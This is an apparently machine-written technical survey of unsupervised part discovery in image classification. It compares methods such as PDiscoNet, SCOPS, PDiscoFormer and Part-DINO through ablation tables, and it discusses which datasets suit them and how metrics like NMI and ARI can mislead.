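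The presence loss keeps parts from going unused. For each part, it takes the highest value anywhere in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}} = 1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\max_{x,h,w}\,\bar a^k_{h,w}(x)$$

The bar means that each value is first averaged with its neighbours, so a high value at a single position is not enough to satisfy the loss. One clear appearance of a part per batch is enough, so the user does not have to guess how often the part is visible.

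### Which ingredients matter

Van der Klis and colleagues trained the network on CUB-200-2011 with 16 parts, leaving out one component of the method at a time. The table gives classification accuracy and normalised mutual information (NMI), which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well the discovered part at a location predicts the annotated one.

| PDiscoNet, 16 parts | NMI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
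| Complete | 56.87 | 87.49% |
| Without orthogonality loss | 36.12 | 86.17% |
| Without equivariance loss | 40.22 | 86.60% |
| Without part dropout | 46.37 | 86.93% |
| Without concentration loss | 52.44 | 86.77% |
| Without modulation | 53.45 | 86.36% |
| Without presence loss | 55.18 | 87.21% |

On birds, the orthogonality loss matters most and the presence loss makes little difference, but on a mixed collection of objects the presence loss matters most. NMI varies by more than 20 points in the table and accuracy by only 1.3, so someone who tuned the method by accuracy alone could lose a third of the part quality without noticing. The smaller differences may be due to chance, since the table gives no measure of spread.

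The dropout rate involves a trade-off, which van der Klis and colleagues studied with 8 parts:

| Share of part vectors dropped | Accuracy | NMI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86.90% | 45.30 |
| 30% | 87.31% | 49.22 |
| 50% | 86.72% | 50.08 |
| 70% | 86.26% | 49.63 |
| 90% | 83.34% | 54.42 |

Raising the part dropout rate from 0.3 to 0.9 increases NMI by about five points but lowers accuracy by four points. The paper explains that at 0.9 each part often has to identify the bird alone, so the network has little incentive to learn how parts complement each other. If the method drops each part independently, a rate of 0.9 removes all eight parts in 43% of cases, and the classifier then learns nothing from the image. The paper recommends a rate between 0.3 and 0.7.

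A high rate may also encourage leakage, where the evidence credited to a part includes information from elsewhere in the image. The feet of two sparrow species may look identical, but the receptive field at the feet often includes the head, so a trainable backbone can learn to encode information about the head in the feature vectors at the feet. NMI would not detect this, because it depends only on where the parts are. Van der Klis and colleagues acknowledge that their part maps do not guarantee that a part vector depends only on the marked region.

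### Rebuilding features

Without class labels, some other task has to tie the parts to the picture. In SCOPS, introduced by Hung, Jampani and colleagues (2019), in *SCOPS*, the task is to rebuild the features of a frozen VGG-19. A separate segmentation network looks at the photograph and outputs $K$ part maps $R^k$ and a background map. Each part also has one vector $b_k$, which is the same for all images. Training adjusts the network and the vectors to minimise

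$$\sum_{h,w}\Big\lVert V_{h,w}-\sum_{k=1}^{K}R^k_{h,w}\,b_k\Big\rVert^2$$

where $V_{h,w}$ is the VGG-19 feature vector, enlarged to the resolution of the image. Nothing is hidden from the network. What ties a part to a region is the shortage of vectors. With eight vectors for thousands of faces, the error can only be small if each vector resembles a type of feature that recurs, and if its map is high where that feature occurs.

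This is the same sum of non-negative patterns that Collins and colleagues compute by factorisation, but here a network predicts the maps. It can therefore learn from large collections in small batches and then process a single new photograph. Training a network also allows further losses, and Hung and colleagues add concentration and equivariance losses and a constraint that keeps the part vectors perpendicular. They also multiply the VGG-19 features by a saliency map, which estimates where the main object is, so that the parts don't have to account for the background. An unsupervised method produces the saliency maps, so SCOPS needs no labels or hand-drawn masks for the new images. However, it needs images of a single macro-category, and VGG-19 learned its features from ImageNet labels.

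On unaligned faces with 8 parts, the landmark error was 15.0% of the distance between the eyes. It rose to 28.5% without feature rebuilding, 22.1% without saliency, 21.9% without concentration and 18.6% without equivariance. Feature rebuilding alone gave 23.5%, so adding the shape and background constraints lowered the error by 8.5 percentage points.

### Rebuilding colours and comparing images

VGG-19 features are coarse, and a part map that follows them has blurred edges. Choudhury, Laina and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction*, found a worse problem: clustering the features sometimes groups the borders between parts instead of the parts, because a receptive field that straddles a border sees a pattern of its own. A pixel, on the other hand, nearly always belongs to one side or the other. They therefore have the part maps rebuild a simplified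 image in which each part has a single colour:

$$\mathcal{L}_v = \sum_{k}\sum_{u} M_{k,u}\,\lVert I_u-\bar I_k\rVert^2$$

$M_{k,u}$ is the share of part $k$ in pixel $u$, $I_u$ is the pixel's colour and $\bar I_k$ is the average colour of the part in that image. If the part covering a white belly extends onto a dark wing, its average turns grey and the error rises. A second loss has the same form but uses VGG-19 features instead of colours, so that each part is also uniform in those features.

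These two losses work within one image. To make part 3 mean the same thing in every photograph, Choudhury and colleagues average the features of each part into a descriptor $z_k$ and add a contrastive loss, which pulls matching items together and pushes others apart:

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_k\cdot\hat z_k/\tau}}{e^{z_k\cdot\hat z_k/\tau}+\sum_{j\neq k}e^{z_k\cdot z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\hat z_k$ is the descriptor of the same part in another, randomly chosen image, and the sum runs over the descriptors of different parts in the other images of the batch. The parameter $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar descriptors. A fourth loss enforces equivariance.

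With four parts on CUB-200-2011, the complete method reached an NMI of 46.0 with the background excluded, compared with 34.9 for plain k-means on VGG-19 features. The method's score fell to 29.3 without equivariance, 29.7 without uniform features, 38.5 without colour and 41.3 without the contrastive loss. Replacing the contrastive loss with one that only pulls matching parts together gave 34.0, which is worse than having no loss across images, probably because nothing then prevents all the descriptors from becoming alike. On fashion photographs the colour loss mattered most, since trousers usually have one colour. The method should therefore do worse on parts with strong internal contrast, and Choudhury and colleagues give car wheels and striped clothes as examples.

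The method needs no class labels, but it uses hand-drawn foreground masks during training, which help considerably. With the masks, even k-means on the foreground beat SCOPS in all ten PASCAL-Part classes tested. Choudhury and colleagues then removed all labels by replacing the masks with unsupervised saliency and using networks pre-trained without labels. Parts still emerged, but the result depended heavily on the pre-trained features. The score was 42.7 with features from DINO, a transformer, and 31.9 with features from a convolutional VGG-16.

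### Hiding most of the image

Xia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints*, use image restoration to tie the parts to their outlines. Their method needs neither class labels nor masks for the new images. One training step runs as follows:

1. The method cuts the image into square patches and hides 90% of them. An encoder turns the visible patches into feature vectors.
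2. A second network looks at the complete image and produces one descriptor $D_k$ for each part and one for the background. A frozen transformer, followed by one trainable layer, supplies a feature vector for every position.
3. A softmax over the similarities between the feature vector and the descriptors gives the share $P^k_{h,w}$ of each part at each position.
4. The method fills every hidden position with the mixture $\sum_k P^k_{h,w} D_k$.
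5. A decoder rebuilds the image from the visible features and the fillings.

The loss compares the rebuilt image with the original, half by pixel values and half by the features of a frozen VGG-19, so it depends indirectly on ImageNet labels.

At a hidden position, the decoder receives little more than the identity of the part, so it has to take the colour and texture from visible patches of the same part. Suppose a black wing borders a yellow head. If the part map marks a strip of the wing as head, the decoder will tend to paint the strip yellow and the error will rise. Correcting the boundary lowers the error. The descriptors come from the complete image, including the hidden patches, but a few dozen vectors cannot store the details of every patch.

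On PartImageNet with 50 parts, NMI was 55.1 with 90% of patches hidden, compared with 45.5 at the lowest share tested and 43.4 at the highest. The decoder depends less on the descriptors when too few patches are hidden, and has too few examples of each part's appearance when too many are. Without the restoration task, NMI fell to 22.3.

Xia and colleagues also need losses that keep the maps from collapsing. Each part must appear at least once in a small group of images, and each image must contain at least one part. Another loss matches each descriptor to the features of its own region and separates it from those of other parts. Removing that loss raised NMI with 8 parts from 33.5 to 55.7, but some of the resulting models only separated the object from the background, so it is necessary to look at the maps as well as the score.

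### From convolutional networks to transformers

The concentration loss in SCOPS and PDiscoNet assumes that a part is small, compact and occurs once. Snakes, open wings and plants with several flowers violate this assumption. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2024), in *PDiscoFormer*, kept most of PDiscoNet's design and its need for class labels, but they replaced the ResNet with the transformer DINOv2 and the concentration loss with total variation:

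$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tv}} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}\sum_{h,w}\left|\nabla a^k_{h,w}\right|$$

The symbol $\nabla$ is the change between neighbouring positions. The change is zero inside a uniform area, so for a sharply defined part the sum is roughly the length of its outline. The next table compares the two penalties for maps of different shapes, each with equal values inside the part and zero outside.

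| Shape of the part | Spatial variance | Length of outline |
|---|---|---|
| One block of 3 × 3 positions | 1.3 | 12 |
| A strip of 1 × 9 positions | 6.7 | 20 |
| Two 3 × 3 blocks, centres 4 apart | 5.3 | 24 |
| Two 3 × 3 blocks, centres 10 apart | 26.3 | 24 |

The variance penalty is five times as large for the strip as for the block, though both cover nine positions. It also increases with the distance between two flowers, while the total variation penalty does not depend on that distance.

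The looser loss is not enough by itself. An entropy loss penalises dividing a position among several parts. A Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise to the scores during training, which can change the winning part when scores are close and so favours clear assignments. A background loss requires the background to appear in every image, preferably near the edge. A normalisation step with separate weights for each part replaces the modulation vectors.

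With 16 parts on birds, removing the orthogonality loss lowered NMI from 73.4 to 70.6, a much smaller drop than the 21 points in PDiscoNet, probably because DINOv2's features already separate the parts. The equivariance loss remained important, since NMI fell to 56.9 without it. Removing the total variation loss had a small effect on NMI but cut accuracy from 88.7% to 80.2%.

PDiscoFormer also trains much less of its backbone, updating only the position embeddings and a few extra tokens that do not belong to any patch. With the backbone completely frozen, NMI was still 69.5, but accuracy fell to 85.1%.

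The same losses failed on a ResNet-101. With 16 parts on the bird dataset, NMI was 35.6, compared with 56.9 for PDiscoNet with the same backbone. On a flower dataset, training collapsed and accuracy stayed below 9%. Aniraj and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks pre-trained on ImageNet need the compactness assumption. The experiment does not separate the effect of architecture from that of pre-training, because DINOv2 was also pre-trained on far more images and without labels.

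### Taking boundaries from image contrast

If a pre-trained transformer already separates parts this well, it may be possible to skip training. *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* does this with a method called Part-DINO. The main obstacle is that some of DINOv2's square patches contain more than one part, as did 22% of the 26,459 patches on objects. Patches nearer a boundary also tended to have more ambiguous features (correlation of about 0.4).

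Part-DINO takes its part boundaries from the photograph. SAM 3, a pre-trained segmentation model, first separates the object from the background. An edge detector then measures the contrast at each pixel. The watershed algorithm treats contrast as height and floods the resulting landscape from its low points, placing boundaries where the pools meet. This gives about 500 small regions for a bird. Part-DINO enlarges the DINOv2 feature map to the size of the image and averages the features inside each region. K-means clusters the averages from a set of reference images into $K$ prototypes, one per part. Part-DINO then assigns each region of a new photograph to the part with the most similar prototype.

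With four parts on birds, NMI was 53.9 when both the prototypes and the assignments used regions, and 32.8 when both used patches. Contrast also worked better than edges computed from the DINOv2 features, scoring 65.5 against 56.4 with 16 parts. Because the method depends on visible edges, it can merge parts of similar brightness, and a cast shadow can produce a false boundary. It still scores below the restoration method of Xia and colleagues on birds.

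"Training-free" means only that Part-DINO needs no training on the new dataset. Computing the foreground mask takes about 560 milliseconds per image, far longer than all the other steps together. If the images show several kinds of object, Part-DINO builds separate prototypes for each kind, so someone has to sort the reference images by kind.

### What convolutional networks keep

| Method | Labels or masks for the new images | What training changes |
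|---|---|---|
| Region grouping | Class labels | Whole convolutional network |
| PDiscoNet | Class labels | Whole convolutional network |
| SCOPS | Unsupervised saliency maps | Separate segmentation network |
| Contrastive reconstruction | Foreground masks, or unsupervised saliency | Separate segmentation network |
| Masked restoration | None | Encoder, decoder and descriptor network |
| PDiscoFormer | Class labels | Part layers and a few backbone embeddings |
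| Part-DINO | Foreground masks from SAM 3 | Nothing, apart from k-means |

The evidence in favour of convolutional backbones is weak. Aniraj and colleagues ran PDiscoNet, with its original losses, on both a ResNet and a transformer. On birds, accuracy with the ResNet rose from 86.2% to 87.5% as the number of parts grew from 4 to 16, while accuracy with the transformer fell from 88.6% to 84.0%. On one version of PartImageNet, the ResNet had the higher NMI, but the transformer did better on a second clustering score. On a larger version, the transformer had the higher NMI. PDiscoNet was also slower than the newer PDiscoFormer, processing 248 images per second compared with 326.

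Convolutional networks can also learn part-like channels from class labels without any of the losses above. Guo and Farrell (2025), in *LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery*, changed only how the network summarises each channel before classification. Ordinary max pooling keeps a channel's highest value, and their leaky max pooling also subtracts a small fraction $\epsilon$ of every other value. A 2 × 2 channel with a single 1 and three zeros still scores 1, but a channel of four ones scores $1-3\epsilon$. Training thus favours channels that respond in only one place. This did not give one clean detector per part, because many channels still responded to several patterns and most responded to the most distinctive part, such as a bird's head. Guo and Farrell had to keep only the strongest channels for each image and train a second network on images with the most distinctive region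 erased.

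## Choosing images that share parts

Part discovery depends on the choice of images as well as on the network, because a pattern can recur across a dataset only if most of the images contain it. Xu-Darme and colleagues trained PARTICUL separately on birds and on cars. They later wrote, in their work on CODE, that PARTICUL works only on datasets whose images all belong to one macro-category, because a more varied training set has few patterns common to all its images.

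### Why a wheel detector fails on a bird

The restriction to images that share parts comes from PARTICUL's locality term. The softmax makes a wheel detector activate somewhere even in a picture of a bird, and the term averages over all training images, including those without wheels.

Suppose half of the images show cars and half show birds. A wheel detector puts 95% of its activation into one block on the cars, but only 20% into its best block on the birds. The locality term is then −(0.95 + 0.20)/2 = −0.575. If the detector also gives high weights to the channels that respond to birds' heads, and finds heads on birds and wheels on cars equally well, the term can fall to −0.95. The loss therefore favours a detector that mixes two unrelated parts, and its final value doesn't show whether this has happened.

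The gradient has the same effect. It includes the factor $B(1-B)$, where $B$ is the best block's share of the activation. This factor is 0.16 for the birds and 0.05 for the cars, so each bird picture contributes a gradient about three times as large as that of a car picture in which the detector already works.

How common does a part have to be? Suppose a less distinctive pattern, such as the outline of the object against the sky, reaches a locality of 0.6 in every image. With the figures above, a detector for a part that appears in a share $q$ of the images does better only if

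$$0.95\,q + 0.20\,(1-q) > 0.6$$

or if $q$ is above 53%. Birds' legs, visible in about five sixths of the photographs in CUB-200-2011, pass easily. A car's side mirror would not pass in PartImageNet, where cars make up only 23 of the 158 classes. The exact threshold depends on the assumed figures, but a part that most images lack will usually lose to something more common.

### Results on mixed images

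Van der Klis and colleagues compared methods on three datasets that differ in how many parts their images share. Nearly all CelebA faces show every landmark. The birds in the second dataset have the same parts, but some are hidden. In PartImageNet, most parts belong to only a few of the categories. The table gives the NMI for the largest number of parts tested.

| Images | Parts | Region grouping (Huang and Li) | PDiscoNet | Clustered DINO features |
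|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, CelebA | 16 | 62.2 | 77.4 | 3.3 |
| Birds, CUB-200-2011 | 16 | 43.9 | 56.9 | 50.6 |
| Mixed, PartImageNet | 50 | 10.2 | 41.5 | 37.8 |

Region grouping did worst on the mixed images, although van der Klis and colleagues had adapted it to these images by changing its assumption about how often parts appear. With 8 parts, a single part covered the whole object, and with 25 parts, none of the parts the classifier relied on lay on the object. Region grouping's accuracy never exceeded 74.2%, compared with 90.8% for an ordinary ResNet-101.

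PDiscoNet avoids this mostly through its presence loss, which encourages one clear appearance of each part per batch. Removing the loss lowered NMI by less than two points on birds. On PartImageNet, with 8 parts, it lowered NMI from 27.13 to 12.22, a larger drop than removing any other component caused. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. Van der Klis and colleagues suggest that the loss stops one prototype from taking over and becoming an object detector.

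The effect on birds can be larger in other networks. When Aniraj and colleagues removed the same loss from their transformer-based PDiscoFormer, NMI fell by 12 points on birds and by 11 on PartImageNet. Keeping the loss is therefore safer, even when all the images show one macro-category.

Clustered DINO features fail in the opposite situation. They came close to PDiscoNet on mixed images, but on CelebA they scored 1.4 with 4 parts and 1.1 with 8. The clusters separated clothing, hair and face, so all five landmarks fell into one part. Clothing and hair recur across the photographs, so the method found shared patterns, but coarser ones than the annotations. Foreground masks do not solve this. In *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, the same clustering scored below 4 on CelebA with and without them.

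High scores on mixed images also need careful interpretation, because a method can get them by recognising whole objects rather than their parts. PartImageNet has 41 part labels, and its 11 object groups share none of them, so a snake's head and a bird's head count as different parts. If all the labels were equally common and evenly spread over the groups, a model that identified the group perfectly but never divided an object into parts would have an NMI of nearly 80, higher than any method has reached on this dataset.

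Xia and colleagues came across a version of this problem. With 50 parts on PartImageNet, removing the loss that separates their part descriptors raised NMI slightly, from 55.1 to 56.4, but the average number of parts found per image fell from 9.3 to 3.9. Results on mixed datasets should include this average alongside NMI.

A second useful check is to count how often each discovered part appears in each category. Van der Klis and colleagues found that one of PDiscoNet's parts appeared mainly on bipeds, quadrupeds and birds, and another only on fish, reptiles and snakes. The DINO clusters appeared about equally often in all categories, which suggests that each had several meanings.

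### Setting how rare a part may be

Methods that train on mixed images have to allow parts to be absent. When Xia and colleagues instead required all 50 parts to appear in every image, as an earlier method does, training collapsed and NMI fell from 55.1 to 1.9. Their own loss asks for each part only once per small group of images, so the size of the group determines how rare a part may be. If a part is visible in a share $q$ of the images, the chance that a random group of $G$ images lacks it is $(1-q)^G$:

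| Share of images showing the part | Groups of 8 that lack it | Groups of 64 that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | almost none |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 85% | 27% |

If a group lacks the part, the loss pushes the part's descriptor towards something else, so small groups suit only common parts. On PartImageNet, NMI was 43.9 with groups of 16 and 55.1 with groups of 64. But large groups also let the model learn rare things that nobody wants as parts. On CelebA, NMI fell from 59.6 with groups of 8 to 25.5 with groups of 32, because the model used its parts for sunglasses and hands instead of dividing the face. Xia and colleagues chose groups of 8 for a single category and 64 for mixed images, so someone with a new dataset has to know roughly which kind it is. In PDiscoNet, the batch size plays the same role as the group size.

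When Aniraj and colleagues raised the number of parts from 8 to 50 on PartImageNet, they noticed that the number used within any one group of animals or vehicles stayed almost constant. For mixed images, a sensible starting point is therefore the total number of parts across all categories, which is much larger than the number on one object.

### Separate detectors for each class or category

Another way around the restriction is to split the dataset into subsets whose images share parts. CODE splits it by class. Each class has its own detectors, and only images of that class contribute to their loss, so a bus detector is never trained to find parts on a bird.

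CODE needs a class label for every training image, and the number of detectors grows with the number of classes. With four detectors per class, ImageNet needs 4,000, and Xu-Darme and colleagues had not run the version with six because of limited resources. Each detector still takes little compute to train because the classifier stays frozen, and different classes can train in parallel. But car wheels and bus wheels get separate, unconnected detectors, so someone who wants one wheel detector has to match them afterwards. For a new image without a label, CODE relies on the classifier's estimate of the class. Xu-Darme and colleagues tested how well CODE recognises unfamiliar images, so it is unclear how reliably its detectors follow their parts.

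Part-DINO splits images by macro-category, which needs much less labelling because someone has to sort only the reference images. To choose prototypes for a new photograph, Part-DINO uses DINO's summary vector, which describes a whole image, and averages it over the reference images of each category. It places the photograph in the category whose average is most similar to the photograph's own summary vector, then assigns the photograph's regions only to that category's parts.

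If this routing step mistakenly sends a photograph of a seal to the fish category, every part in that photograph gets a fish label. The step also has no "none of these" option, so an unfamiliar object receives parts from the closest category.

Part-DINO's results are mixed. On the version of PartImageNet with 109 classes, its NMI with 50 parts was 30.1, lower than the 40.4 for ordinary clustering of DINO patches with the same foreground masks. Its adjusted Rand index, a second clustering score, was higher, at 65.4 against 60.0. On the version with 158 classes, it scored higher on both measures. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the separate prototypes, because Part-DINO also replaces square patches with regions that follow the image's edges.

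Dividing the data too finely can also produce worse parts. Xia and colleagues tested a model with four separate parts for each of the 158 classes, 632 in total. Its NMI was 47.6, compared with 55.1 for a model with 50 parts that the classes could share. They attribute the difference to the number of examples per part. Each class has only about 130 training images, while a head shared by all quadrupeds appears in thousands.

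### Class-wise models on Caltech-256

Simon and Rodner's class-wise constellation models also work on Caltech-256, which has 30,607 images of 256 kinds of object. With VGG19, adding the parts raised accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points, from 82.4% to 84.1%, compared with 9.1 points on birds.

The two gains are not quite comparable because, on the birds, Simon and Rodner also gave the classifier an estimated bounding box and trained it on mirrored images. Parts may also matter less when the classes look very different, since one can tell a car from a horse without inspecting the wheels. The AlexNet experiments are more informative because they include a control in which the classifier uses randomly chosen channels.

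| Dataset | Whole image only | With random channels | With constellation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011, birds | 52.2% | 60.3% | 68.5% |
| Stanford Dogs | 55.9% | 63.3% | 68.6% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets, cats and dogs | 78.6% | 82.7% | 85.2% |
| Oxford Flowers | 90.4% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Caltech-256, mixed objects | 71.4% | 72.4% | 72.6% |

Choosing channels with the constellation model instead of at random added 8.2 points on birds and 5.3 on dogs, but only 0.2 on Caltech-256. The gain there was probably small because the last step of the method counts how often each channel is used and gives the classifier the same top ten for every class. Few parts are common to a horse, a teapot and a bicycle, so these channels are unlikely to be good part detectors for any of them. The class-wise models were meant to avoid relying on parts shared by all classes, but the final count in effect brings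 that restriction back.

### One object, large enough, in a few poses

Images of a single macro-category can still be unsuitable if they contain several objects. Simon and Rodner assume that each image contains one object of interest. PDiscoFormer can handle several objects, but it doesn't identify which parts belong to which object. For example, two birds side by side produce one head map with two peaks.

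Repeated parts are also a problem for the locality term. A car seen from the side shows two wheels. If a detector scores both equally, the best block holds only 50% of the activation. If the front wheel scores 3 higher than the rear one, its block holds about 95%. The loss therefore falls when the detector exploits any small difference between the wheels, so a "wheel" detector may turn into a front wheel detector.

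The Oxford Flowers photographs, many of which show several flowers, are a harder case. Aniraj and colleagues ran PDiscoNet on them with a transformer backbone and 8 parts. The classifier was 97.4% accurate, but the parts taken together overlapped the flowers with an IoU of only 13%. PDiscoFormer, which doesn't assume compact parts, reached an IoU of 70%.

The object also has to be large enough for the grid. With VGG19, a head, a body and a tail side by side need three of PARTICUL's 3 × 3 blocks, or 144 pixels, which is 64% of the width of a 224-pixel photograph. Enlarging the photograph to 448 pixels halves the required share to 32%. For CelebA, researchers usually keep only the photographs in which the face covers more than 30% of the picture, so their results do not show how well the methods work on small faces. Simon and Rodner left small objects to future work. Cropping small objects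 with an object detector first is probably the best remedy, although training the detector may require bounding boxes.

Pose variation matters most for methods that use positions, such as the constellation models, which need a separate view for each pose and enough images to learn each view. Van der Klis and colleagues note that some earlier methods, which learn parts by reconstructing the image, work only if the objects dominate the image in similar poses or come with foreground masks.

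Masks help more when the images are varied. With 4 parts on birds, SAM 3 masks raised the NMI of clustered DINO patches from 31.2 to 39.8. With 8 parts on PartImageNet, they raised it from 19.2 to 32.9. When only one of two methods uses masks, the difference in their scores can therefore be due more to the masks than to how the methods find parts.

### Test images that the backbone has already seen

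A frozen backbone may already have been trained on the test images. All 20,580 photographs in Stanford Dogs are also in the ImageNet training set, so a standard ImageNet network has already learned from the test photographs and their breed labels, and its accuracy on them would be too high. Simon and Rodner removed the test images from ImageNet and trained AlexNet from scratch on the rest. The dog results in the table above come from that network. They did not report the standard network's accuracy, so the size of the bias is unknown.

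Overlap between the training and test images distorts classification accuracy most directly. Its effect on where parts are found is less clear, but a network's features may well describe a photograph it was trained on better than a new one. PartImageNet has the same problem because all its images come from ImageNet. Searching for near-duplicates between the two collections and dropping them from the test set takes less computation than retraining the backbone.

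### Checking a new dataset

A random sample of about 100 images is enough for most of the checks:

1. Write down the parts you hope to find and count how many images show each one. PARTICUL needs a part to be visible in most of them. For rarer parts, use a method with a presence loss and set the group or batch size with the formula above.
2. Sort the sample by macro-category. If there are several, decide whether someone can sort the whole collection.
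3. Count the images with more than one object, and note any part that occurs several times on the same object.
4. Measure the object in grid positions. Enlarge or crop the images if it covers fewer than about nine in its longer direction.
5. Look at the poses. If the object is always in the same place, shift some images at random to test whether the detectors follow it.
6. Check whether the background recurs as reliably as the object does, in which case a foreground mask is worth the effort.
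7. Find out what the backbone was trained on and search that collection for your test images.

Industrial inspection images pass many of these checks because they usually show one product from one angle. *Component-aware anomaly detection framework for adjustable and logical industrial visual inspection* (2023) uses DINO features to divide product images into components, then compares the components' areas. According to the paper, this method can miss fine differences in texture, so it is better suited to detecting missing or wrongly sized components than scratches. *CSAD* (2024) trains a component segmentation network without part annotations and reports higher accuracy and lower latency than earlier methods on MVTec LOCO AD, a benchmark of product photographs. The fifth check is especially important for industrial images because a fixed camera lets a detector succeed by memorising a position.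 Products with many identical screws or pins fail the third check.

For medical images, the first check is whether the target is a part that most images share or a rare abnormality. Nearly every chest X-ray shows the heart and ribs, so a part discovery method has a chance of finding them. A tumour that appears in 2% of the images is too rare to count as a shared part. Even if a loss required only one appearance in every group of 64 images, about a quarter of the groups would contain no tumour, and nothing in PARTICUL's training would favour learning it.

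## Measuring whether a part stays the same across images

A detector may mark the head in the dozen test images someone has inspected but something else in the other 5,782 test images of CUB-200-2011. Annotated parts let researchers check every image. For methods that divide an object into parts, researchers mostly report keypoint error, normalised mutual information (NMI) and the adjusted Rand index (ARI). For classifiers that compare image patches with stored examples, they use scores for consistency, stability and distinctiveness. Bad parts can score well on any one of these measures because each leaves something out.

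### Keypoint error

To compute the keypoint error, van der Klis and colleagues reduce each discovered part to its centroid, its average position in the image. They then fit a regression that predicts the annotated points from the centroids, and measure the distance between the predicted and annotated points on test images. For faces, they fit the regression on 5,379 images and test it on 283.

The regression allows for useful parts that are not centred on an annotated point. The centroid of a head part may lie between the eye and the nape, and the regression can learn the offset to each. But it can also use all the centroids to predict each point, so it may place the tail fairly well from the positions of the head and body even if no discovered part covers the tail.

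*Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* reports an error with a similar name but defines it as the distance from each centroid to the nearest annotated keypoint, divided by the image size. With this definition, a part can move from the head in one photograph to the tail in the next without raising the error. A bird in CUB-200-2011 has up to 15 keypoints, so almost any position on it is close to one of them.

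### Mutual information and the Rand index

NMI and ARI avoid distances. For each visible keypoint, one looks up which discovered part covers it, so that every keypoint has an annotated label and a discovered one. Both measures then compare the two sets of labels. Write $U$ for the discovered label and $V$ for the annotated one. NMI is

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(U;V)}{H(U)+H(V)}$$

The entropy $H$ is the average uncertainty about a label in bits, and the mutual information $I$ is the amount by which knowing the discovered label reduces the uncertainty about the annotated one. ARI counts pairs of keypoints instead:

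$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S-E}{M-E}, \qquad M = \frac{P_U+P_V}{2}, \qquad E = \frac{P_U\,P_V}{N}$$

Here $P_U$ is the number of pairs with the same discovered label, $P_V$ is the number with the same annotated label, $S$ is the number that share both labels, and $N$ is the total number of pairs. $E$ is the value of $S$ expected by chance, so random labels score about 0. Perfect agreement scores 1 on both measures, and papers usually multiply the scores by 100.

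Given 50 head keypoints and 50 wing keypoints, one method might find two parts that are each 90% pure. The first covers 45 heads and 5 wings, and the second covers 5 heads and 45 wings. Another method might find four perfectly pure parts, two covering 25 heads each and two covering 25 wings each.

| | Two parts, each 90% pure | Four pure parts |
|---|---|---|
| $I(U;V)$ | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| $H(U)$ and $H(V)$ | 1 and 1 bit | 2 and 1 bits |
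| **NMI** | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| $S$, pairs alike in both labels | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| $E$, expected by chance | 1,213 | 594 |
| $M$ | 2,450 | 1,825 |
| **ARI** | 0.64 | 0.49 |

The four pure parts have the higher NMI, and the two mixed parts have the higher ARI. Splitting the heads and the wings into two parts each lowers NMI only a little, because the discovered label still determines the annotated one. It lowers ARI more, because it separates 625 pairs of heads and 625 pairs of wings that belong together. For most purposes the four pure parts are the better result, because a person can merge the two head parts and the two wing parts, which brings both scores to 1. Merging cannot remove the wings from a mixed head part.

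Even the ranking by NMI depends on how NMI is normalised. The formula above divides by the mean of the two entropies. Dividing by the larger entropy instead gives the four pure parts a score of 0.50, which puts them below the two mixed ones. A paper that reports NMI should therefore state which normalisation it uses.

One also has to compute both measures over the whole test set at once, as van der Klis and colleagues do. If the scores were computed per image and averaged, a method could get a perfect score even if it labeled the head "part 1" in one photograph and "part 3" in the next.

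The number of parts also limits the score. If the 15 bird keypoints were equally common, a method with four parts could reach an NMI of at most 68, and one with eight parts at most 87. Results with 16 parts are therefore not comparable with results with four. The annotation labels left and right eyes, legs and wings separately, so a method that found every kind of part perfectly but did not tell left from right would score about 95.

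Neither measure counts false detections. If a leg detector marks a twig when the legs are hidden, the mistake doesn't affect the score because the picture has no visible leg keypoint. The score also depends on whether it includes keypoints that a method assigns to the background. The contrastive method of Choudhury and colleagues, with four parts on birds, has an NMI of 43.5 in the usual comparison and 46.0 with the background excluded.

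### Faces that fall into a single part

On CelebA, the same parts can score well on one of two metrics, keypoint error and NMI, and poorly on the other. The table shows results with four parts. Errors are percentages of the distance between the eyes, except for Part-DINO (from *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*), which uses the nearest-keypoint definition.

| Method | Labels or masks used | Keypoint error | NMI | ARI |
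|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered DINO features | None | 11.36 | 1.38 | 0.01 |
| Masked restoration | None | 11.44 | 56.13 | 37.20 |
| PDiscoNet | Identity of each person | 11.11 | 75.97 | 69.53 |
| Region grouping (Huang and Li) | Attributes such as "smiling" | 8.75 | 56.69 | 34.74 |
| Part-DINO | Foreground masks | 10.81 (nearest keypoint) | 45.07 | 32.20 |

The clustered DINO features have about the same keypoint error as PDiscoNet and slightly lower error than masked restoration. But their NMI is close to zero because all five landmarks fall into one part, so the part label does not distinguish one landmark from another.

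The error stays low because faces have similar proportions. In upright photographs, the left eye is at roughly the same offset from the middle of the face, so the regression can place all five landmarks from one centroid. If the eyes are 60 pixels apart, an error of 11.36% is about 7 pixels. These parts could be used to find the approximate position of the eyes, but not to tell whether a classifier relied on the eyes or the mouth.

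A low NMI on CelebA does not prove that the parts are bad. Xia and colleagues consider five landmarks around the eyes, nose and mouth too few to show whether a part map follows the outline of the face. The annotation also has no label for sunglasses, so their model's NMI fell because it assigned parts to them, although detecting sunglasses might be useful.

### Scores on birds

The next table gives published results on CUB-200-2011 with 16 parts. ViT-B/14 is a mid-sized transformer that cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels.

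| Method | Labels or masks used | Backbone | Keypoint error | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region grouping (Huang and Li) | Class labels | ResNet-101 | 12.60 | 43.92 | 21.10 |
| PDiscoNet | Class labels | ResNet-101 | 7.67 | 56.87 | 38.05 |
| PDiscoNet | Class labels | ViT-B/14 | 5.95 | 68.63 | 43.41 |
| PDiscoFormer | Class labels | ViT-B/14, partly trained | 5.74 | 73.38 | 55.83 |
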